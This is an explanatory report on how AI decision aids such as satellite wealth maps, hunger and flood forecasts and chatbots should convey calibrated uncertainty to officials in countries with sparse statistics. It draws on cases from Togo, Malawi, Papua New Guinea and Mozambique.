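# How AI decision aids should express uncertainty to officials in data-sparse states

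## Officials, models and missing statistics

A decision aid is a model whose output informs a decision that an official still makes. Weather forecasts and revenue projections are old examples. Machine learning has added maps that estimate poverty from satellite images, new forecasts of hunger and flood, and chatbots that answer officials' questions in ordinary language. Any of these can be wrong, so a good aid comes with a statement of how likely its output is to be right. That likelihood is difficult to estimate everywhere, and most difficult in countries with few statistics. The models learned mostly from data on better documented places, so their probabilities may not hold in these countries, where officials have little other data to check them against.

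### Decisions and the models behind them

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to extend Novissi, its emergency cash programme, beyond the capital region, where it had already paid about US$22 million to 600,000 informal workers. It could not afford to pay everyone, so it decided to start with the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. It had no household-level data to go by, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies. It did have national household surveys, but INCLUDE's *Update on Togo's Novissi emergency fund* explains that these could support poverty estimates only for the nation or for whole regions. The government therefore had no existing figures it could use to rank the cantons by poverty.

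To fill the gap, researchers took a large household survey as the truth and trained an algorithm to predict living conditions from features of each area. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, gives the example of metal roofs, which go with wealth. The researchers then ran the algorithm over satellite images in squares of 2.4 km and averaged the estimates, weighted by population, a step that J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* describes. Officials in Malawi used similar sources to find the poorest neighbourhoods for COVID relief, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *AI powering a revolution in identifying the poorest*.

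Food warnings rest on a longer chain of evidence. In February 2026 Somalia activated its National Preparedness Plan for the first time, which brought in US$50 million from a World Bank crisis fund for early response. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) traces that decision to a regular monitoring report. The same data system feeds the Bank's hunger projections, which combine macroeconomic forecasts, older indicators such as poverty rates, and field monitoring. Flood forecasts cover a shorter period, but they also require someone to move people or stocks before anyone knows the outcome. Health planning looks less like forecasting, but a ministry deciding where to put clinics often works from modelled death rates and a population projected from the last census.

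Officials also put questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, reports a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The survey, sponsored by Google, covered South Africa, India and Brazil but none of the world's poorest countries, so usage in a data-sparse ministry could be quite different. IGC's *From promise to practice* describes a purpose-built tool, the World Bank's ImpactAI, which summarises research on past programmes for officials dividing scarce money. IGC, a research centre that advises governments, also worked with Zambia's statistics agency to test whether GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could turn survey answers into job and industry codes. The model beat human coders on industry and on broad occupation. This task was easy in one respect, because the model had the respondent's own words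 to work from. A budget officer who asks a general chatbot what share of a district's children are stunted needs it to supply a fact about the country.

A statistical predictor, such as a wealth map or a flood forecast, uses measurements to estimate a number for a given place and time. It is trained on cases where someone had measured the true value, so its developer can compute its past errors directly. A language-model assistant, such as a chatbot, answers questions in words, using patterns in its training text and any documents its operator supplies. IGC notes that the training text reflects mainly North American and European usage and norms. The assistant may express confidence as a percentage or a "probably", but sometimes a reader has only its fluent tone to go on.

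By default, both kinds of aid produce output even where they have little or no evidence. Satellites photograph every square kilometre, so a wealth map can show an estimate for every area, and a chatbot will often write a tidy paragraph about a district that few texts describe.

### What makes a state data-sparse

A data-sparse state is a country whose censuses, surveys or registers are missing, or are too old or patchy for the decision at hand. The same country can be data-sparse for one decision and not for another. Togo's surveys were adequate for estimating a national poverty rate but no use for choosing among cantons. A country can also be poor without being data-sparse. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026) point out in *Data for Development* that Burkina Faso and Senegal have statistical systems on a level with those of much richer countries.

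Old surveys are the most common problem. In nearly six of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old, and the median date of the latest health survey is 2015. Low-income countries produce a survey of household consumption, the usual basis for measuring poverty, only once every seven years, according to the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*. Between surveys, statisticians extrapolate. For Nigeria, they used the 2018 survey and national accounts data to estimate a poverty rate of 34.8% for 2022. The rate was 41.8% in the 2022 survey, which was released later. Prinsloo and Stacy reckon that programmes targeting households by poverty status would have missed millions of them.

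Censuses have also become less common. They supply the denominators for almost every rate a ministry uses and the lists from which surveys draw their samples, so a missing census weakens later surveys. According to UNFPA (2026), the UN's population agency, 85% of the world's people lived in countries that held a census in the decade to 2024, down from 93% in the decade before; 35 countries held none. Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo has US$200 million in donor commitments for its second census but had not begun fieldwork by July 2026. Completed censuses can also miss people. *Disappearing people*, by Espey, Tatem and Thomson, cites a follow-up survey indicating that South Africa's 2022 census undercounted the population by up to 31%. It also cites a UN estimate that the latest census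 round left out one in three Africans, counting both those missed by censuses and those in countries where none took place.

Registers of births and deaths update every day, so they could fill some of these gaps if they were more complete. UNICEF's *Every Child Counted* reports that nearly half of children under five in sub-Saharan Africa have no birth registration. According to allAfrica's *Only 40 Percent of Nigerian Births Registered* (2026), Nigeria's population commission said in August 2026 that the country registers only about 40% of its births. Death registration is even weaker in much of Africa, where most deaths leave no official record.

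Recent budget cuts have made this worse. In 2025 the UN's Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys sent a questionnaire to 130 national statistical offices and published the results as *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*. Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 reported less money since January 2025, including all 11 from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Only half the offices replied, and it is hard to tell how that biases the results, because an office in serious trouble has more reason to answer but fewer staff to do it.

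Hunger monitoring has shrunk in the same period. The World Food Programme interviewed 1.1 million households in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. FEWS NET, the US-funded famine warning network, went offline from January to June 2025. World Bank staff report that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for analysis in the 2026 Global Report on Food Crises had no usable data on acute food insecurity.

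### The Demographic and Health Surveys

Some official statistics depend heavily on a single programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which has produced more than 450 household surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. A typical survey covers 5,000 to 30,000 households, with questions on topics from child deaths and vaccination to water supply. The data include approximate locations, so researchers can study local patterns. For 24 countries, the DHS were the only source behind the UN's estimates of maternal mortality, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the DHS also supplied 57% of the under-five mortality data for the least developed countries in the UN's 2024 population estimates.

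USAID, the US government's aid agency, paid for most of this, and ICF, a US company, ran it. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a contract worth about US$237 million that was to last until 2029. *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee (Abdel Ghany, 2026) reports that surveys were then in progress in 25 countries. Our World in Data lists 23, and adds that in ten of them interviewers had finished their work and only the analysis was incomplete. For some months researchers could not request data for new projects. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation provided US$39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added US$4 million. According to *Good News* (Bordelon, 2026), the news that the programme would continue came on 23 January 2026.

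The revived Demographic and Health Surveys programme is narrower than the one that was cut. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, found 16 surveys under way in February 2026, with a smaller team and no work on the next questionnaire revision; some countries had postponed theirs. By May the number was 15, and ICF had released six new datasets in six months. At the end of August, Abdel Ghany reported that the programme still had no clear governance structure and had dropped its technical support and training for countries. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a UN task force plans to propose long-term arrangements in March 2027.

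When surveys lapse, decision aids lose a source of local labels, meaning true values measured in the place of use. Models learn from these labels, and officials would use them to check a model's output. ICF is also developing a tool that answers plain-language questions from DHS data, but its answers about a country can be no more recent than that country's last survey.

### Confidence and the ways it goes wrong

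Confidence is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right or that an event will happen. For example, a map might give a canton a 70% chance of being among the poorest 100, or an assistant might express its confidence less precisely by writing "this is probably the current figure".

An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims come true. If a calibrated aid gives each of 50 cantons an 80% chance of needing help, about 40 of them should need it. Calibration describes a group of claims, so the outcome in a single canton cannot confirm or refute it. An aid can also be calibrated overall but overconfident about some districts. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims at 80% confidence, 600 about well-surveyed districts and 400 about remote ones. If 540 of the first group and 260 of the second come true, the total is 800 and the aid is calibrated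 overall. But its claims about remote districts come true only 65% of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant can leave an official unable to tell which answers are right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about health budgets, gets 30 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 30%. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. But since every answer has the same confidence, the official cannot use it to separate the 30 right answers from the 70 wrong ones.

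This assistant lacks ranking ability, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Here every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. If the assistant instead attached 90% to its 30 right answers and 80% to its 70 wrong ones, the AUROC would rise to 1 because every right answer would outrank every wrong one. But the assistant would become badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of still only 30%. An official who knew the pattern could sort the answers perfectly, but one who took the numbers at face value would rely on the 70 wrong answers as well as the 30 right ones.

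Both properties can fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a contest in which participants trained models on three surveys with measured consumption, then predicted poverty in three newer surveys from which the organisers had withheld the consumption data. The final test used data from 2022, after COVID. Models that relied on education, housing and employment often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. The organisers give the example of a model that treats employment as a sign of welfare, which will show no change if people keep their jobs while real wages collapse. These errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging over more households does not cancel them. Distribution shift can also occur between places, as when a model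 trained on villages near a main road is used to produce figures for villages a day's walk from one.

The aid's remaining option is to abstain, which means declining to give an answer and saying so. A map might show estimates for 700 of 1,000 localities and mark the other 300 "no estimate, no survey nearby", making its answered share 70%. Printing 50% on those 300 would instead be a claim that about half of such localities need help, which can be badly wrong.

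### Chance and ignorance

A model can give two localities the same 30% chance of flooding for different reasons. In one, fifty years of river records show that the floodplain floods in about three years out of ten, but nobody can yet know whether next year will be one of them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. The other locality has never had a river gauge, and the model returns 30% because that is the national average. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more data would remove, and some years of measurement might move the estimate to 5% or to 80%.

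If the ministry accepts both figures and can only act or hold back today, it should make the same choice in both localities. The two cases differ if it can gather more data first, because a new gauge would change the estimate a good deal in the second locality and very little in the first. An official cannot tell from the number alone which case she is dealing with.

The line between chance and ignorance can depend on how far ahead a forecast is made. A flood that is a matter of chance a year ahead may be predictable three days ahead. The distinction is clearer for past poverty rates, because last year's rate in a canton is already a fact and any doubt about it comes from ignorance. The seven-point error for Nigeria was of this kind.

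### A relief decision in 1,000 localities

A hypothetical example illustrates these terms. After a bad season, a ministry must decide for each of 1,000 localities whether to send relief. Of these, 400 are remote and have no recent survey, and the other 600 are better documented.

Sending relief to a locality costs 20, whether or not the locality needs it. If the ministry doesn't send relief, the loss is 100 if the locality needed it and zero if it didn't. The units could be thousands of dollars, but only the ratio between the two costs matters for the choice.

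A decision aid gives the ministry the probability that each locality needs relief. The ministry sends relief wherever this probability exceeds the action threshold, above which acting costs less on average than not acting. The two costs determine this threshold. Staff can compare the aid's probabilities with survey results in the 600 documented localities, but they would have to send someone to the remote 400 before they could check the probabilities there.

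## Which errors in confidence lead to wrong decisions

The ministry's choice in each of the 1,000 localities depends only on whether the aid's probability is above or below the action threshold. An error of any size leads to the wrong choice if it moves the probability across that threshold, and otherwise has no effect on the choice. Whoever builds or buys an aid should therefore write down the decision, its options and what each would cost before asking what uncertainty the aid should report.

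### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose sending relief to a locality costs 20, and withholding it loses 100 if the locality needs it. If the probability of need is p, withholding relief loses 100p on average. Sending is cheaper when 100p is more than 20, so the action threshold is 20/100, or 0.2. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting averts.

A threshold this low makes sense even though the ministry will send relief to many places that turn out not to need it. A needless delivery wastes 20, while missing a locality that needs relief costs 80 more than sending it would have, so the ministry breaks even when four deliveries in five prove unnecessary.

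The formula assumes that relief averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, the ministry gains 50 from reaching a locality in need, and the threshold rises to 20/50, or 40%. The formula also assumes that officials know the costs. If they can only estimate that the loss is between 50 and 200, the threshold lies between 10% and 40%. They can then still decide whether to send relief when the probability of need is 5% or 60%, but at 25% the right choice depends on the actual loss.

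A third assumption is that the budget covers every locality above the threshold. Togo's did not, so its government had to pick the 100 poorest cantons. For that choice, the ranking of the cantons mattered more than the probability assigned to each.

### What a wrong probability costs

The table shows the average cost per locality in three cases where the aid gives the same wrong probability to all 400 remote localities.

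| Stated probability | True probability | Ministry's choice | Cost of that choice | Cost of the better choice | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Hold back | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 30% | 10% | Send | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 90% | Send | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Over 400 localities, the excess is 6,000 when the aid gives 10% and the truth is 35%, and 4,000 when it gives 30% and the truth is 10%. The gap between 60% and 90% is the widest of the three but adds no excess, because both figures are above the 0.2 threshold. A buyer who compared aids by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, would rank the aid with this harmless gap last.

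For a single threshold, miscalibration matters only when the threshold falls between the stated and the true probability. The harm then depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. If the true probability is 35%, an aid that gives 19% does as much harm as one that gives 1%. If it is 21%, either estimate costs the ministry only 1 per locality.

Correcting an aid's average estimate is not always enough, because the aid may still fail to tell high-risk localities from low-risk ones. Suppose the true 35% is the average of 200 localities at 5% and 200 at 65%. An aid that gives all of them 35% is calibrated, and the ministry sends relief everywhere at a cost of 8,000. If the aid could tell the two groups apart, the ministry could send relief only to the 200 localities at 65%, at a cost of 4,000, and accept an average total loss of 1,000 across the others. Ranking the localities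 better would therefore save 3,000.

The aid should give the probability, because printing only "send" or "hold back" would build one ministry's costs into everyone's advice. A roads agency that must spend 75 to avert a loss of 100 should act only if the probability of that loss is above 75%. If the aid gives 60% when the true probability is 90%, the agency will hold back and lose 90 on average instead of spending 75. The relief ministry's own costs will also change when fuel prices do. The aid's builder should check the probabilities most carefully around the thresholds that known users have.

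Errors near a cut-off are common even in good models. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to predict the wealth of African neighbourhoods on an index from 0 to 100, based on what households own. Their model explained 75% of the variation, about as much as any published model. But when they used its single best estimates to classify neighbourhoods with a poverty line of 20, they missed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods and wrongly classified 13% of the others as poor.

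Their remedy lets an official set a separate limit for each error, which suits a ministry that loses four times as much from a miss as from a needless delivery. But these limits are percentages, so the total loss also depends on how many places are in need. If the ministry loses 80 for each miss and 20 for each needless delivery, and 100 of 1,000 localities are in need, then missing 20% of those 100 loses it 1,600. Delivering needlessly to 13% of the other 900 loses it 2,340. If 500 localities are in need, it loses 8,000 from misses and 1,300 from needless deliveries.

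### Predictions pulled towards the average

Wealth maps tend to make poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer, because developers usually train the models behind them to minimise the average squared error. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of an image that looks like a neighbourhood with a wealth score of 80. If the training data include one such neighbourhood and thousands that score around 70, the model makes smaller errors on average by predicting something closer to 70.

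Across about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, a line fitted to the predictions against the true scores had a slope of 0.79. Two clusters whose true scores differ by 10 points therefore get predictions that differ by 7.9 points on average. If the average score is 32, a village with a true score of 18 would get a prediction of about 21, above a poverty line of 20.

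An official can make a wrong decision even when the model is well calibrated. A model that fully minimises squared error predicts the true average among places with the same input data, so the places it puts at 21 do average 21. The official errs by treating that average as settling which side of the line a village is on. A village with a prediction of 21 might have a 45% chance of being below the line, and a ministry that acts when the chance exceeds 20% would want to act there. An aid for such a ministry should therefore report the probability of being below the line as well as the best estimate.

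That remedy works only while the new places resemble those in the training data. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is most severe. The predictions are then pulled toward an average that comes largely from better-off places, so the probabilities for remote places can be too low. In the relief example, this could produce the case where the stated probability is 10% and the true one is 35%.

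If the pull were equally strong everywhere, places would keep the same order, and Togo would have picked the same 100 cantons. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found that the pull also depends on whether a place is urban. In all ten countries they studied, models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth. When they simulated giving aid to the regions with the lowest predicted wealth, rural areas received less than their share where towns were much richer than the countryside. But the models also relied heavily on buildings and roads as signs of wealth, so they could miss some poor city-dwellers in countries that had many. Adjusting urban and rural predictions separately helped in some cases, provided the researchers had reliable records of which places were urban.

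The pull of predictions toward the average can also hide a policy's effect. Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, used predicted village wealth to judge whether extending Uganda's electricity grid had made villages richer. With a conventionally trained model, they estimated a gain of 0.13 units on their wealth index (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.24). When they trained the model with a penalty for bias in any fifth of the wealth distribution, the estimate rose to 0.22 (0.08 to 0.37). An energy ministry could easily have read the first result as showing no clear benefit.

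When Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud trained models with the same penalty, the slope rose to 0.99, but the share of variation explained fell from about 75% to between 67% and 70%. A simpler correction leaves the model unchanged, measures the slope on labelled cases held out from training, and stretches the predictions to compensate. Dividing by a slope of 0.79 also enlarges the random errors by about a quarter, so the stretched predictions are better for comparing groups of villages, but the original ones are usually closer for a single village. Both corrections also depend on labels. The team held out clusters at random from surveyed countries, so the slope could well be different in a country without surveys.

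### Errors shared across a region

Officials often need to estimate a total as well as decide what to do in each place. Suppose the ministry must order food for everyone in the 400 remote localities, each with 1,000 people, and its population map is typically off by 200 per locality. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the typical error in the total is 200 × √400, or 4,000 people, which is 1% of the 400,000. If the map is 200 too low everywhere, the errors add up and the order falls short by 80,000 people.

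Even a weak correlation between the errors greatly increases the error in the total. If n places each have a typical error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). In this example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical error in the total from 4,000 to about 25,600.

The range printed beside each locality could look the same in all of these cases, so an official cannot find the range for the total by adding up the local ranges. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, warns users against doing so in its *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) and tells them to go back to the model's simulated predictions instead. A builder can make this easy by supplying several hundred simulated versions of the whole map. The official then adds up each version and looks at the spread of the totals.

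Simulations cover only the errors their builder thought of. In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments. The policy would pay if a model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people. Drought struck almost every district, and the government and its partners judged that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid (Reeves, 2017).

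African Risk Capacity (2016) checked the satellite rainfall data and found that they matched Malawi's rain gauges. The error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, and the rain had fallen at the wrong times for it. Because the model applied the same assumption to the whole country, adding up the districts' results could not cancel the error. With the 90-day variety, the model did trigger a payout of about US$8.1 million, which Reeves reports arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi had declared an emergency. According to VOA, the insurer rejected ActionAid's report, but its account of the maize matches the report's.

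Papua New Guinea's population estimates show how much can depend on one such assumption. A first UN estimate, based partly on structures visible in satellite images, was 17 million, while the government's figure was 11 million. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*, census officials objected that outside the towns, not every house-like structure can be counted as a household. If they were right, the method would overcount in nearly every rural district at once. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that a population of 17 million would have moved the country from the lower-middle-income group to the low-income group.

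The revised estimate, released by UNFPA and the national statistical office, was 11,781,559 for 2021. WorldPop built it from household counts in 16,903 census units, mostly collected during a campaign to distribute malaria nets, and predicted the populations of the other 15,197 units. WorldPop published ranges with the estimates but warned that systematic biases most likely remained. The PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025) then put the 2024 population at 10,185,363. At the growth rate the office reports, that implies about 9.4 million in 2021, so the model's figure was a quarter higher. It is hard to tell how much of this gap is the model's error, because the census has been criticised too. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) quotes an academic who said that the census fell short of UN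 standards.

### The dispute over rural people in population grids

Gridded population datasets divide the world into small cells and spread census counts across them, often with the help of satellite images of settlements. Ministries and aid agencies use them to plan clinics, vaccination and disaster relief. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compared five of these datasets with dam authorities' reports of how many people they moved out of reservoir areas for 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The population figures came from about five to nine years before each dam was finished. All five datasets were too low, by 53% for the best (WorldPop) and 84% for the worst. The researchers suspected that censuses miss rural people.

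An undercount of that size across the countryside would be a shared error. In *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculated that it would leave between 1 and 2.6 billion people uncounted, which they doubt. Some families leave a valley decades before the dam is finished, so a grid may correctly show fewer people than the authority later reports. Two thirds of the sites are in China, and without them one grid's bias shrinks from 67% to 12% while WorldPop's grows from 53% to 71%. Koebe and colleagues think the grids mostly assign people from small settlements to the nearest larger one. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and their overall result held up without China and with an earlier comparison date.

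In December 2025, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who make the grids, gave a more specific explanation in their reply to the dam study. The models treat water as permanent, so a grid for 2000 may show nobody on land that a reservoir covered only in 2008. This fault would appear at dam sites in particular, and they estimate that it misplaces less than 2% of the world's rural population. WorldPop adds that the differences between the datasets largely disappear if people within five kilometres of the reservoirs are also counted. The Finnish researchers have since added a note to Aalto University's announcement of their study, saying that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

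The critics are more convincing about what the dam sites show. Errors of a few kilometres cancel out when a ministry adds up a province's population, though they still matter to a team taking vaccines to one valley. But the five-kilometre check compares the grids with one another, and they all depend on censuses. If a census missed a fifth of a province's villagers, the grids could agree closely and all be too low. Neither the dam study nor the replies to it can show whether this happens.

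### When nobody knows the probability

All of this assumes that a true probability exists and that someone could estimate it. Scoones (2026), in *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?*, argues that this assumption is often false for drought in Zimbabwe. Weather and climate are complex, hazards such as drought and heat compound each other, and models may have had little training data on African soils and crops. He thinks a precise probability in such cases hides the uncertainty and encourages misplaced confidence. He wants farmers and agricultural advisers to weigh forecasts against their own experience and local signs such as the wind. He still accepts that forecasts can help, and cites randomised trials in India that appear to show this.

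Malawi's insurance supports Scoones, since the model's count was precise but very wrong. The relief ministry still has to send aid or hold it back, though, and if it holds back, it is acting as if the chance of need is below one in five, even if nobody writes that number down. A better reply to Scoones is to replace the single number with a range.

Suppose the aid can only place a remote locality between 5% and 40%. Sending relief could then cost up to 15 more than the best choice, and holding back up to 20 more. Now add a third option: for 8, the ministry can keep a small stock nearby that would avert 60% of the loss. Its average cost runs from 10 at the low end of the range to 24 at the high end, which is never more than 5 above the best choice. The ministry can pick it without deciding where in the range the truth lies. (Paying for a survey before deciding is another such option.)

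The weakness of a range is that someone has to choose its ends. If the aid can't rule out anything between 0% and 100%, the small stock could cost 28 more than the best choice, while sending relief could cost at most 20 more. The ministry should then send relief everywhere, and the aid has contributed nothing to the decision. A range can also be too narrow. After the failure in Malawi, GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund run by the World Bank, published an analysis that varied the drought model's inputs to see how much its results changed. A similar analysis in 2015 would have helped only if someone had thought to vary the model's assumptions about maize.

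Options that do tolerably in every case also have limits. None of the Malawian officials and experts Reeves interviewed would have renewed the insurance. They preferred what he calls "no-regrets" spending, such as irrigation, weather stations or a contingency fund. But he spoke to them before any payout had been agreed. The premium was US$4.7 million and the drought response cost about US$395 million, so Malawi would have to save the premium every year for 84 years to pay for one such drought. The year before, the same insurer had paid Mauritania, Niger and Senegal US$26 million for premiums of US$8 million.

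Governments that lack their own evidence tend to rely on evidence from elsewhere. *Decision-making under epistemic, strategic and institutional uncertainty during COVID-19* (Asthana, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studied six countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh, and found that all of them turned to expert advice and to evidence from other countries and international organisations. A ministry that does this has to judge how closely those other places resemble its own country, which is also the difficulty with using a model trained abroad.

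## Finding where a model has too little data behind it

A model trained in one country can make errors in another because the places look different, the outcome is more or less common, or the same signs predict a different outcome. Developers can find unfamiliar-looking places from the input data alone. They need an extra assumption to estimate how common the outcome is, and local labels to find out whether the signs still predict the same outcome.

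### How a new place can differ

A global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil, gives estimates for central Africa although none of its samples came from there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, use it as an example of a shift in the inputs, because the environment of a new region can lie outside the range of the training data. Most machine-learning models fit complicated patterns well within that range but extrapolate badly beyond it. Anyone who has the input data for both regions can detect this kind of shift without knowing the outcome.

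COMSA, a surveillance project in Mozambique, estimates what people die of by interviewing their caregivers about symptoms, a method called verbal autopsy. Software then assigns each death a cause. If the software was trained on hospital deaths, its training data had a different mix of causes from deaths at home. But *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) argues that a given disease probably produces similar symptoms in both settings. In that case, only the base rates (how common each cause is) differ.

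A base-rate shift can make an aid's confidence badly wrong. Suppose 10% of the ministry's documented localities need relief and 40% of the remote ones do, and that localities in need look the same in both groups, as do localities not in need. By Bayes' rule, the odds of need in a remote locality are then six times the odds the aid gives. A stated 10% should be 40%, and a stated 4% should be 20%. If the ministry's threshold for sending relief is a 20% chance of need, it should send relief to any remote locality the aid puts above 4%. If it trusts the aid, it will pass over those between 4% and 20%.

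If symptoms stay the same, statisticians can work out the new base rate without knowing the true cause of any local death. Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of malaria deaths and wrongly assigns 10% of other deaths to malaria. If it assigns 31% of a province's deaths to malaria, the true share p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so malaria caused 30% of the deaths. *VA-Calibration* (2026) describes a software package for this kind of correction and includes Mozambique as one of its examples.

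The correction fails if the error rates have changed too, since that changes the relation between inputs and outcome. If the software recognised only 60% of malaria deaths in this province, the same 31% would mean a true share of 42%. A research network called CHAMPS has compared verbal autopsies with tissue samples in six countries, including Mozambique, and *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) found that the error rates varied significantly between countries. An earlier analysis for Mozambique had pooled all six countries to get a larger sample, which risked using error rates that don't apply there.

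Satellite maps that use metal roofs as a sign of wealth can have the same problem. Suppose an aid agency gave metal roofing to every household in one coastal district after a cyclone. The roofs would look the same in the images as those in prosperous inland villages. The model would then produce the same high estimates with the same confidence, and nobody could find the error by studying the images.

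*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled data without assuming something about how that place differs from where the model was trained. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a simple example in which two places differ only in how inputs relate to outcomes, and no amount of unlabelled data from the new place helps. Any check that works without local labels therefore has to assume some part of that relation.

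### Listing the training data by place and year

A buyer can start by asking the developer for a list of the training labels by district and year. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) mapped wealth in 135 countries, and Togo's government used the estimates for its cash transfers. The labels came from 66,819 villages in 56 countries, so 79 countries on the map had none. Even surveyed countries had large gaps; Nigeria's latest survey had reached only 13.8% of its wards, the smallest administrative units. Pettersson and colleagues had labels from about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, but these go back to about 1990, so the total is a poor guide to how many recent labels any one country has.

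How much the age of a label matters depends on the decision. Chi and colleagues combined surveys from as far back as 2000 with input data mostly from 2018, and a model trained only on the 24 countries surveyed since 2015 was about as accurate. Wealth differences within a country seem to change slowly. Among 33 countries with at least two surveys, regional wealth in one survey typically explained 81% of the variation in the next. An old survey may therefore be good enough for ranking districts, but it is much less useful for estimating how many people are poor this year, as the World Bank's contest showed.

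The list should also include what the labels measured. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) used an index of household assets from Sri Lanka's 2012 census as its labels. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets, so even a model that predicted the index perfectly would miss the other eight.

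Counting labels can mislead, though. Several hundred labels from one city may do little to improve predictions for the villages around it, and a model may still predict well in a district with no labels if that district closely resembles a well-surveyed neighbour.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Chi and colleagues found that their model made larger errors far from surveyed places. They fitted a regression that predicts the error at each location from characteristics such as the distance to the nearest surveyed village, and published expected errors for every grid cell and country. But they could fit the regression only where they had survey data, so the expected errors for the 79 unsurveyed countries are extrapolations.

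Places can also be far apart on the map but alike in climate and buildings, or close together and very different. Meyer and Pebesma, who work on environmental mapping, therefore measure the distance between input values. Their method has five steps:

1. Rescale each input so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that inputs with little effect on the predictions count for little.
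3. For each new place, find the distance to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Compute the same index for the training cases and use those values to set a cut-off.

In their illustration, the new place is 2.46 away from its nearest training case, and training cases are 2.29 away from each other on average. Dividing the first distance by the second gives an index of 1.07. Places with an index below the cut-off make up the "area of applicability", where the model's average error should match its error in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Step 5 uses the distance from each training case to the nearest case outside its own test group.

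The original cut-off is the value that 95% of training cases fall below. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, gives a later rule that sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma generated outcomes for all of Europe from real climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere. They ran 972 simulations with 25 to 100 sampled locations each. Inside the area of applicability, the error matched the cross-validation error on average. In the simulation they examined most closely, with outcomes between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

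The area is of little use without its matching error figure. When the sample points were clustered, as they usually are in surveys, testing on random points gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, while testing on whole clusters gave 0.039 and a much larger area. Each figure was roughly right for its own area, so a developer who reported the small error with the large area would mislead users by understating the model's error.

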